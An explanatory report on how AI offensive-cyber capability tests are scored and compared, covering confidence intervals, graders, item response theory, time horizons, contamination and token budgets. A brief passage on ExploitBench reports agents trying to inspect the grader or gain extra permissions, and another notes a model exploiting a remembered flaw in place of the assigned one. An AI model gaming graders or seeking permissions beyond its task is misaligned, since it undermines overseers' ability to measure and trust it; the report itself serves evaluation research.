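AISI lets each model attempt The Last Ones ten times, and reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in three of its attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the model's success rate precisely, since a model with a true rate of 20% or 50% could easily have produced the same result.

The Wilson method is a standard way to calculate the range of plausible success rates. It includes every true rate under which the observed result would not be too surprising, with the cut-off set so that the range contains the true rate in about 95% of experiments. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the range is about 11% to 60%. This uncertainty carries over to pass@k. A model with a true rate of 11% would succeed at least once in five attempts about 44% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would do so about 99% of the time. The 92% in the worked example is therefore an estimate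 with a plausible range of about 44% to 99%.

Perfect results are uncertain too. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range in all 12 runs. Under the Wilson method, this result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%, so the model might still fail nearly one time in four. The simplest textbook formula would give a margin of error of zero, which is absurd and a good reason to prefer Wilson's.

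At this scale, small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap that The Decoder notes is within the margin of error. Another AISI post gave Mythos Preview 73% at expert level, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5. The score may differ because the set of tasks was different.

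More runs narrow the range, but slowly. If a model succeeded in 30 of 100 runs, the range would still be about 22% to 40%. Extra runs are also expensive. Mythos Preview's runs on ExploitBench cost an average of about $204 each, so a hundred runs at each of the 41 flaws would cost more than $800,000. AISI has released a tool called optstop that is meant to use the money better. According to AISI's summary, it keeps running a test where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

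Some errors will also go undetected no matter how many times a test is run. The Wilson method assumes that the runs are independent, which they were not in AISI's July incident. It also doesn't account for flaws in the test itself. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) mentions that a setup error on Zero Energy gave the model a head start. Repeating the test with the same error would have made the result more precise but no more accurate. The choice of tasks also limits what repeated runs can show. CyScenarioBench has ten scenarios, and running each of them a thousand times would show little about how a model would perform on an eleventh.

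### Who or what decides that a run succeeded?

An automatic check needs few resources and gives the same answer every time. ExploitBench uses one for all 16 milestones. The check runs the model's exploit on a clean copy of V8 that the model could not have altered, repeats this three times with the memory arranged differently, and gives credit only if the exploit works each time. This undercounts exploits that work only sometimes, which Lee and Brumley accept in order to reward reliable ones. In the main set of runs, models made 429 submissions that relied on fixed values, and none earned credit. Agents sometimes tried to inspect the grader or gain extra permissions, but these attempts also failed.

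But an automatic check may show that a model broke in without showing how. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags. The benchmark also has another model read each attempt and judge whether it used the intended flaw, and Cheng and colleagues counted only 157 successes by that standard. Claude Opus 4.6 lost a larger share, falling from 36 to 15. Whether Mythos Preview's other 69 successes should count depends on the purpose of the test. An attacker would be happy with a different way in, but a tester who wants to know whether a model can exploit a particular flaw learns little from a run that exploited another one.

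Lee and Brumley argue that ExploitBench doesn't need such a judge because its checks are tied closely enough to the skill they measure. Their argument is mostly convincing, but OpenAI describes a run in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and achieved full code execution through a different one that it remembered. A judge like ExploitGym's would have rejected that run.

Lee and Brumley object that the verdicts of model judges vary and carry the biases of the model doing the judging. OpenAI nevertheless moved towards a model judge for SEC-Bench Pro, a benchmark of finding flaws in JavaScript engines. It found that the public grader was not accurate enough at identifying which part of the code had caused a failure, which limited the highest score a model could get, so it had an agent trace the cause and check it. The new grader may well be an improvement, but its scores are not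 directly comparable with those from the old one. AISI has published a statistical framework for testing how reliable model judges are, and anyone who relies on one should probably run such a test first.

Human experts are slower and more expensive than automatic checks, but they notice problems that nobody thought to check for. When OpenAI had Astra attack a browser, the company's experts could supervise it and validate the results but could not offer it ideas. Astra had a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that its copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that version, which took another 12 hours. An automatic check would presumably have recorded a success at 29 hours, leaving the company unaware that the result was slightly wrong.

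### How testers set the difficulty

A success rate of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. AISI rates difficulty by the experience a person would need to complete a task. This scale is easy to explain, but the tasks that are hard for people are not always the ones that are hard for models.

Irregular's FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, has four tiers based on predicted difficulty. If the predictions were right for models, success rates would fall from each tier to the next. Sol's rate barely changed, at 14% on Easy challenges, 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard. Irregular's results for Astra were 63%, 30% and 39%, so it too did better on Hard than on Medium. The tiers may still be sensible for people, but solving 39% of the "Hard" challenges is weaker evidence of a model's ability than the label suggests. Neither model solved any of the seven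 Elite challenges, though by the Wilson method, zero out of seven is compatible with a true success rate as high as 35%.

Experts can also misjudge individual tasks. Before ExploitBench existed, Lee and another specialist discussed a way to exploit one of the flaws it now includes. They dismissed the method as too complex to work reliably, but Mythos Preview carried it out.

Liu and colleagues keep the task the same and change how much the model knows, so they don't have to predict anything. For a web application, the model gets only the address at the first level, learns which pages are vulnerable at the second, and learns the type of each flaw at the third. GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of the web tasks in the main results and 33.0% when it had more concrete hints. On the simulated networks, hints raised its score from 31.7% to 46.3%. Comparing these scores shows how much of the difficulty lies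 in finding the flaw, which can't be learned from a label such as "expert".

Sometimes the testers do not know the highest possible score. Some of the 20 recent V8 flaws that OpenAI collected may not allow full code execution under the test conditions. Astra's 39.0% could therefore be closer to the highest achievable score than it appears.

### Cost and time per success

Testers increasingly report the resources a model used as well as how often it succeeded. One reason is that the success rate stops being informative once a model gets everything right, as Astra did on the original ExploitBench. On SRE-Bench, Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol over four attempts. Their success rates won't show that difference once both models score close to 100%.

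Cost also matters because attackers have budgets. Cost per success is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. The total includes failures because nobody knows beforehand which attempt will work. Mythos Preview made three runs at each of 41 flaws at about $204 a run. The total was roughly $25,000, or about $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. That is well below Google's $10,000 reward, but the reward is for an exploit of the version in use at the time, and Mythos Preview had an easier, fixed target.

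Leaving out failed runs can make the cost per success look far lower. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, it achieved one full exploit, in a run that cost $17.80. A company could truthfully quote that figure, but the 123 runs cost about $10 each on average, so the cost per success was around $1,200. Mythos Preview had a similar cost per success but exploited 18 flaws, so cost per success is only useful alongside the success rate.

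Attempts vary so much in price that a weak model may cost less per success than a strong one. According to The Decoder, AISI found that one attempt at a cyber range with a limit of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open. If a $1.19 attempt worked only once in fifty tries, a success would cost about $60, still less than a single attempt with Opus. An attacker would benefit only if the model could succeed at all and the 49 failures went unnoticed.

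Some published costs are really token counts. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per successful solution was about a third of Sol's, assuming the same price per token for both models. This is a fair way to compare efficiency. But customers and attackers pay the actual price, so the saving shrinks if tokens for Astra, the newer model, are more expensive.

Time is harder to compare, because it depends partly on how busy the company's servers are. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview took an average of 206 turns and about two hours to get outside the sandbox. GPT-5.5 took 181 turns but nearly eight hours in the two runs where it got out. Lee and Brumley limit turns and record time and cost separately, because a time limit would penalise models on slow servers and a cost limit would penalise expensive ones. A turn limit can also put some models at a disadvantage, as Sol's trouble with the 300-turn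 cap showed.

Elapsed time still matters to defenders because it is roughly how long they have to notice an attack. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. That was the best of twelve runs, and a typical run took longer.

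## How are many results combined into a ranking or a trend?

Testers rarely run every model on every test, so ranking models by their average percentage would favor those that weren't given the hard tests. AI testers have therefore borrowed item response theory, a method exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. For trends over time, testers more often measure a model by how long a skilled person would need for the same task.

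### Putting models and tasks on one scale

In item response theory, each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Testers estimate both from the record of which models solved which tasks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, uses the simplest version, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains. The chance that a model solves a task is:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

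Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns the difference between them into the probability that the model solves the task, which is 50% when they are equal. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable.

Two models that took different tests can be compared through a third that took both. Suppose model A solves 60% of an easy test and model B solves 40% of a hard one. A third model solves 80% of the easy test and 30% of the hard one. It did better than A and worse than B, so B should rank first, even though A's percentage is higher than B's. Software makes the same kind of comparison across dozens of models at once.

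CAISI stretches the scale so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For two models attempting the same task:

odds ratio = 10^(difference / 400)

A 200-point lead therefore multiplies the odds by 10^0.5, or about 3.16. If the weaker model has a 50% chance, its odds are 1 to 1 and the stronger model's are 3.16 to 1. That gives the stronger model a chance of 3.16/4.16, or about 76%. The same lead turns a 10% chance into 26% and a 90% chance into 97%, so the gain in percentage points depends on the weaker model's chance. Chess Elo ratings use the same formula. In both cases, only the differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary.

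When CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 999. The 261-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 4.5 times the odds of solving a given task. However, these scores combine cyber with software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber alone, which is more useful to a reader interested in hacking.

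CAISI also uses the method to fill in missing results. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of its CTF test and used those results to estimate a score of 32% for the full test. Only a footnote distinguishes this figure from the ordinary scores beside it.

### What a single number hides

The simplest version of item response theory assumes that a stronger model has the same advantage on every task. CAISI's July results for two leading models don't fit that assumption well. Mythos Preview was far ahead on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, while GPT-5.5 was ahead on CTF Archive, a set of 285 difficult puzzles.

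| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| CTF Archive, 285 puzzles | 65.6% | 70.5% |
| Average if both tests count equally | 61.4% | 55.6% |
| Average if every flaw and puzzle counts equally | 64.5% | 66.8% |

The last two rows matter because of a property of this version. When two models attempt the same tasks, the one with the higher weighted total always gets the higher ability, whichever tasks it solved. The winner here depends on whether the tester gives equal weight to the tests or to the individual tasks. In its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI weighted tests equally within each field, which would favour Mythos Preview. That seems sensible, since otherwise the test with the most tasks would dominate, but it is a choice. (CAISI's cyber scale also includes two older tests, so its actual scores will differ from these averages.)

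The ranking of models from different generations also varies by task. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Average scores still rise, but the higher-ranked model could be worse at the particular skill someone needs.

The margin of error on a combined score doesn't fully account for models having taken different tests. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a wider margin than other models because its score came from ExploitBench alone. The wider margin allows for the small number of tasks, but it can't show whether a model that is good at writing browser exploits is equally good at attacking networks.

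Testers sometimes express a ranking in months, by finding an older model with similar results and counting the time between the two releases. Months are easy to understand, but the number depends heavily on the tests. In DeepSeek's published results, its V4 Pro matches American models released about two months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the model five months behind on narrow cyber tasks, and CAISI put it about eight months behind across the five fields it tested. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, which is a good reason to trust its figure more than DeepSeek's. AISI's figure is more relevant to cyber, although only eight of the 70 tasks in its comparison were expert level. A gap in months also shrinks when the leading models improve faster, even if the gap in ability stays the same.

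Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-writing, into a cyber index. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The 90% ranges overlap, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

Epoch had to make many decisions to combine the results. Some of its tests count average success and others count the best of up to 16 attempts. Extra attempts make a test easier for every model that gets them, which limits the distortion from mixing the two measures. Epoch also treated 65% as the maximum score on ExploitGym, because the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow a full exploit. It found that the results changed little with any maximum of at least 50%.

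Epoch's index also helps explain why people disagreed about Mythos Preview in the spring. Some early comparisons used a version from before the April release that performed very close to GPT-5.5. Many also relied on tests where both models already scored near the maximum. On harder tests, the released version was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. An index built only from the older tests would have missed this difference, however carefully Epoch had weighted them.

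### Measuring ability in human time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a two-hour horizon may take ten minutes or all day to finish a task that takes a human two hours.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the chance of success:

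p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is similar to CAISI's, but METR bases a task's difficulty on human working time rather than on other models' results, so it can fit a curve to each model separately. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one hour to two has the same effect as lengthening it from four to eight.

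A tester can read off the horizon for any other level of reliability, p:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, its 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours. A horizon therefore means little unless its reliability level is given.

UK AISI applies the method to its narrow cyber tasks, which mostly test one skill at a time, and usually reports the 80% horizon. In its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI makes this claim only for tasks similar to its own.

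The human times are approximate. METR times skilled people and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates how long it would take. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. A task estimated at four hours might therefore take one hour or sixteen. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

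### What happens when a model outgrows the longest tasks

Testers need to see a model fail before they can tell where its success rate drops. If it solves every task, a longer horizon always fits the results at least as well as a shorter one, so the estimate has no upper limit. AISI has nearly reached this point. As of May 2026, its longest task took 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap.

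AISI keeps the cap at 2.5 million tokens partly so that models still fail sometimes. Without the cap, their success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The cap makes models comparable over time, but the resulting horizon is lower than it would be with a larger budget.

Horizon estimates become unreliable well before a model solves every task. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on a set of roughly 230 tasks, mainly software work. When METR, as an experiment, changed all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the results were now better. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve extends further into the long tasks, where there is little data to constrain it. The 80% horizon, meanwhile, almost doubled to over two hours.

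A handful of tasks can also have a large effect on the estimate. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few research tasks on which the model had done very well. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

Errors in the human times matter most at the top of the scale. The longest tasks in a set are likely to include some whose times testers have overestimated, since an overestimate can put a task in that group. METR thinks correcting for this might reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. More timings would help, but they are hard to get. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer.

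### How fast are cyber time horizons growing?

If a horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, or growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Over two years, the horizon would grow by a factor of 8 at the slower rate and about 34 at the faster one.

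Other researchers have applied METR's method to hacking. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used five existing benchmarks, with tasks that would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts.

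| Estimate | Period covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | About five years | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, long trend | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, recent trend | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

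AISI's two estimates are hard to compare directly because they cover different periods. Its Frontier AI Trends Report also describes the eight-month figure as an upper bound, based on expert estimates of how long the tasks take. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from changes in method. But Lyptus also found faster growth in recent years within a single study, which makes it more likely that much of the acceleration is real. To check whether its 4.7-month figure depended on any one model, AISI left out each in turn and got estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

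The studies agree much less about how long the horizons are. Peters found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, while AISI put it at over an hour. Peters acknowledged in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that he gave each model only one attempt. The two studies also used different tasks and human times. If a study's human times were all off by the same factor, its horizons would change but its doubling time would not, so the growth rate is probably more reliable than the horizon lengths.

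Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends. In May, AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. AISI's measurements of these two models' time horizons are also its least reliable, because the models completed nearly all of its tasks.

AISI's latest published work on the trend, from the summer of 2026, found that it was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, for models released over the previous year. If the doubling time at the smaller budget were still 4.7 months, it would be about 2.9 months at the larger one, or 17-fold growth in a year. These figures are only illustrative, because the newest models had already exceeded the 4.7-month trend. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts them off first, and newer models gain the most when AISI raises the cap.

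At the frontier, the larger budget raised the 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The longest task AISI described in May took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation beyond the tasks AISI tested. Lyptus found a similar effect with GPT-5.3 Codex, whose 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from two million to ten million tokens. A company could therefore more than triple a model's reported horizon just by giving it a larger token budget.

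### Did GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview?

At the end of April 2026, AISI published a score of 71.4% (±8.0) for GPT-5.5 on expert-level CTF tasks, compared with 68.6% (±8.7) for Mythos Preview. The 2.8-point difference is smaller than either margin, so these figures don't support ranking GPT-5.5 above Mythos at expert level. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) nevertheless reported that GPT-5.5 had "outperformed" Mythos on a range of CTF tasks.

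The ± is most likely one standard error, which is roughly how much an average would vary if AISI had drawn a different sample of tasks and runs. AISI used standard errors for the error bars in its Trends Report, and the arithmetic fits. The Decoder also lists 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The four scores match 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes out of 105, as would be expected from 21 tasks with five runs each. With 21 tasks and a success rate of about 70%, the standard error would be around 10 points if the model always solved or always failed each task, and less if some tasks went both ways, so 8.0 fits well. A 95% margin of 8.0 would require nearly all the tasks to be about equally hard for the model, which is unlikely.

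If the ± is a standard error, the 95% range is about twice as wide on each side, or roughly 56% to 87% for GPT-5.5 and 51% to 86% for Mythos Preview. The standard error of the difference between them is √(8.0² + 8.7²), or about 11.8 points. GPT-5.5's lead of 2.8 points, which amounts to three successful runs out of 105, is about a quarter of that. The results are compatible with anything from GPT-5.5 being 20 points worse to 26 points better. Even if the ± were a 95% margin, the lead would be well within the margin of error.

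This calculation treats the scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks. In fact, both models presumably attempted the same ones, and an unusually hard set would lower both scores. A tester can remove much of this shared variation by subtracting one model's success rate from the other's on each task and then calculating the standard error of those differences:

SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂

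Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' standard errors, and ρ is the correlation between their results across tasks. If ρ were 0.8, the standard error of the difference would fall from 11.8 points to 5.3. A 12-point lead would then be convincing, although it could not be distinguished from chance using the cruder method. A 2.8-point lead would still be too small to distinguish from chance.

Comparing models task by task also shows which tasks produce a lead. If GPT-5.5 solved a particular task in four of five runs, Mythos Preview solved it in only one run, and they tied on the other 20 tasks, that task would account for the entire gap.

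CAISI's 285 puzzles provide better evidence. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% (±2.7) and Mythos Preview 65.6% (±2.8), where ± is the standard error. (In its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI used ± for a 95% margin on the ability scores.) The lead is 4.9 points with a standard error of about 3.9, so GPT-5.5 is probably somewhat better at these puzzles, but the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Comparing the two models' results task by task might settle which is better.

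The 73% that AISI reported for Mythos Preview earlier in April was an average over five runs per task with up to 50 million tokens. It is unclear why the score later fell to 68.6%. If AISI used the same 21 tasks both times, the successes fell from 77 to 72 out of 105 runs, a difference that could be due to chance. AISI may also have changed some tasks or corrected its grading. The drop probably didn't come from a switch to the newer version of Mythos Preview, because that version did better on AISI's tests. The later report also still listed three completed runs of The Last Ones, which was the older version's result, while the newer version completed six.

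## What makes a score too high or too low?

Margins of error account for luck, but not for problems that push every run in the same direction, such as remembered answers or too small a token budget. Several of these problems can affect the same score, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Remembering old flaws

Contamination raises scores. When someone reports a flaw in a well-known program, the report, the fix and sometimes a working exploit end up online, where AI companies collect training data. ExploitBench gives every model the fix and a description of the flaw, so a model gains little from remembering those and much more from remembering how someone exploited that flaw or a similar one.

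OpenAI doubted GPT-6 Astra's perfect ExploitBench score because some of it may have come from memory. In one run, Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw and used one it remembered instead. Both flaws had been public for well over a year. One run can't show how much of the 100% came from memory, so OpenAI collected 20 serious flaws in V8 that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended.

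| Model | 41 older flaws | 20 flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% (3 September), 31.5% (22 September) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% when it hit fewer limits |
| GPT-6 Luna | 43.4% | 0% |

Only the scores on the older flaws seem to include partial credit, so for most of these models the difference between the columns is weak evidence about memory. Astra's scores are easier to compare, because 100% means it produced a working exploit in all 41 tasks.

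Even so, the fall in Astra's score from 100% on older flaws to 39% on recent ones doesn't measure contamination, although an article on noze.it comes close to treating it that way. Astra got full marks for an older flaw if any of five attempts worked, but its score on the recent flaws looks like an average over attempts. If each attempt had a 39% chance of success on every recent flaw, five attempts would produce exploits for about 92% of them (1 − 0.61⁵). If Astra always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, five attempts would still produce exploits for only 39%. The figure to compare with 100% is therefore between 39% and 92%, and OpenAI could publish it. The recent set also includes attacks on official Chrome releases, which the older set doesn't.

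The recent flaws are more useful for checking Astra's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra had beaten Sol on the older flaws only because it remembered more, the two models should have done about equally well on the new ones. But even on the figures least favourable to Astra, it scored 31.5% to Sol's 11.5%, about 2.7 times as high. Astra also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. Nobody knew about these flaws beforehand, so it can't have remembered a write-up of them. Memory may well have inflated the perfect score, but it probably doesn't explain why Astra is better than Sol.

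OpenAI left out many details of this test. On 1 September it wrote only that Astra's success rate was "much higher" than Sol's. It gave the first numbers two days later on its launch page, and the lower figure for Astra followed in an appendix to the system card, with no explanation of the difference. OpenAI didn't name the flaws, publish scores for rival models or give the number of attempts, though every score on the set is a multiple of half a percentage point, which would fit ten attempts at each flaw. It has good reason to keep the list of flaws private, since a published list would soon become training data, but this prevents outsiders from checking how Claude or Gemini would have done.

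Even a test built on new flaws soon goes out of date. Training data that runs to the end of 2026 will include flaws published that summer. Tests built on unpublished software should last longer. SRE-Bench has 262 compiled programs derived from 19 that developers wrote privately, so models shouldn't have seen them before. Many of the programs are variants of one another, so they provide less independent evidence than 262 unrelated programs would.

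### Tests that strong models have outgrown

Saturation makes strong models look more alike than they are. On Irregular's 22 well-scoped tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% at simulated network attacks and 85% at finding and exploiting flaws. Astra scored 100% on both, so it could gain only 6 and 15 points. On the easiest tier of Irregular's real-world challenges, where Sol scored only 14%, Astra gained 49 points. The well-scoped tasks also test evasion, where Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%. With so much room to improve, that looks like a real lack of progress, which an average over all three skills would partly hide.

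People who build attack tools were complaining about saturation well before Astra. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that by the last quarter of 2025 the company had concluded that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless" (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). He said Armadin's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Those agents had help from additional training and human expertise, so a model straight from its developer might have done worse. Armadin also sells automated attack testing, so it benefits if customers think public tests are inadequate. The complaint still seems fair, given the tests that OpenAI later retired.

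The tests that replaced them require working exploits, use real systems, or add defences to simulated networks. Models are already close to the maximum score on some of them. OpenAI adopted four public benchmarks for Astra, which scored 100%, 88.0% and 85.4% on three. Only the fourth, ExploitGym, leaves much room for a better model, with Astra scoring 42.4%. OpenAI also built Sandbox Bench, which has 22 challenges on software resembling parts of its internal systems. All but one of the flaws in these challenges are zero-days. Astra solved ten challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one, so this test should be useful for at least another generation of models. AISI's Zero Energy range didn't last as long, because two models had beaten it by December.

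Making tests more realistic may improve them for longer than making them harder. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses current software and hardware, so its creators don't need to invent harder puzzles, and its hardest tier remains unsolved. But they still have to decide how to configure each target. In one challenge, they switched off a browser's content sandbox, so the code execution Astra achieved would not by itself have compromised an ordinary browser. A reader who learned only that Astra had broken into a browser would overestimate its ability.

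Slater wants future tests to measure how much effort and money a long attack requires. Axios also reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing frontier models. Classified tests would be much harder to contaminate, but outsiders couldn't check the scores.

### Why testers call a score a lower bound

Companies and other testers often describe their results as a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails a task might succeed with a better scaffold, more attempts or a larger token budget. An attacker may have these, and testers can't try everything an attacker might. This reasoning assumes that the successes reflect real ability. If contamination has inflated a score, the score may be higher than the model's true ability and therefore not a lower bound.

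In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it tests ability at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". The term makes sense for the effort settings a user can choose, but the result isn't an upper bound on what the model could do with more attempts, more tokens or a better scaffold.

UK AISI's results on The Last Ones show how much a token budget can limit a score. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps with 100 million tokens, and its performance was still improving when it reached that cap. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the research paper on AISI's ranges, also found no plateau when it compared seven earlier models at different budgets. AISI reports that no model finished the range with less than 30 million tokens, so with a cap below that, it might have concluded that none could.

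On AISI's narrower tasks, each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by roughly the same number of points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points:

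score at budget T ≈ 5% + 5.4 points × log₂(T / 2 million)

At 100 million tokens, the model would score about 35%. Raising its score from 30% to 55% would take another 25-fold increase, from 50 million tokens to 1.25 billion. The pattern must break down eventually, since no score can exceed 100%. But a rise from 5% to 30% could take a model past a danger threshold, and a company that tested with only two million tokens wouldn't know that it had happened.

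Testing with larger token budgets is not especially expensive. AISI's average run with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and every run cost less than $60. At that average, five runs of each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model. Prices vary, and long ranges cost more, but a company that spends heavily on training a model can afford this.

Until late 2025, many models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly led to more failure. AISI and Irregular found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

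AISI and Irregular suggest capping runs at the budget where the cost per success is lowest. With a lower cap, runs often stop before they can succeed, and as the cap rises above that level, testers increasingly pay for runs that have already gone wrong. This budget is sensible for estimating what a cost-conscious attacker would do, but it may be too low for estimating what a government could do, since a government might be willing to pay ten times as much for one important success.

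### Why scores from different companies don't match

Differences in test settings can easily make one model look better than an equally good one. In its 2025 comparison of company documents, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, noted that Anthropic reported pass@30 for its capture-the-flag tests while OpenAI reported pass@12. Suppose two models each have a 5% chance of solving any task in one attempt. The model given 12 attempts would solve about 46% of the tasks, and the model given 30 would solve about 79%. That 33-point gap would appear in the system cards even if both companies used the same tasks, and in fact they used different ones.

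The units may also differ. According to noze.it, the Chinese company Z.ai reported its GLM-5.3 model's ExploitGym results as the number of tasks solved, 105 and 130, with time limits adjusted for each model's speed. OpenAI reported a percentage, capped tokens and set no time limit. If Z.ai used all 869 tasks, its results come to 12% and 15%, but comparing those with Astra's 42.4% still wouldn't separate differences between the models from differences in the rules.

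Even one tester's chart can contain unequal comparisons. AISI gave its three most recent models ten runs each on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Several others had more than ten runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that, and the two oldest had none beyond it. The number of runs matters because results vary widely. Bowley points out in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that Claude Opus 4.6 completed anywhere from 11 to 22 steps, so a tester who ran it once could have reported either figure.

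Telling a model whether it has succeeded also helps it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 71 of AISI's narrow tasks and The Last Ones, along with five tests from other fields. In the cyber tests, the models learned whether they had completed the task but not whether they were getting closer. This is fairly realistic for a break-in, because intruders can usually tell whether they got in. It would be less realistic for a search for unknown flaws, where it can take a lot of work to find out whether a suspected flaw is real.

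Two testers could use the same total number of tokens and still get different results. In the non-cyber tests, splitting the tokens among several attempts helped least when the model worked in a persistent environment, such as a set of files it could change. Hacking tasks also have such an environment, so one attempt with 50 million tokens may well achieve more than five attempts with 10 million each, though McFadyen and colleagues didn't check this for cyber.

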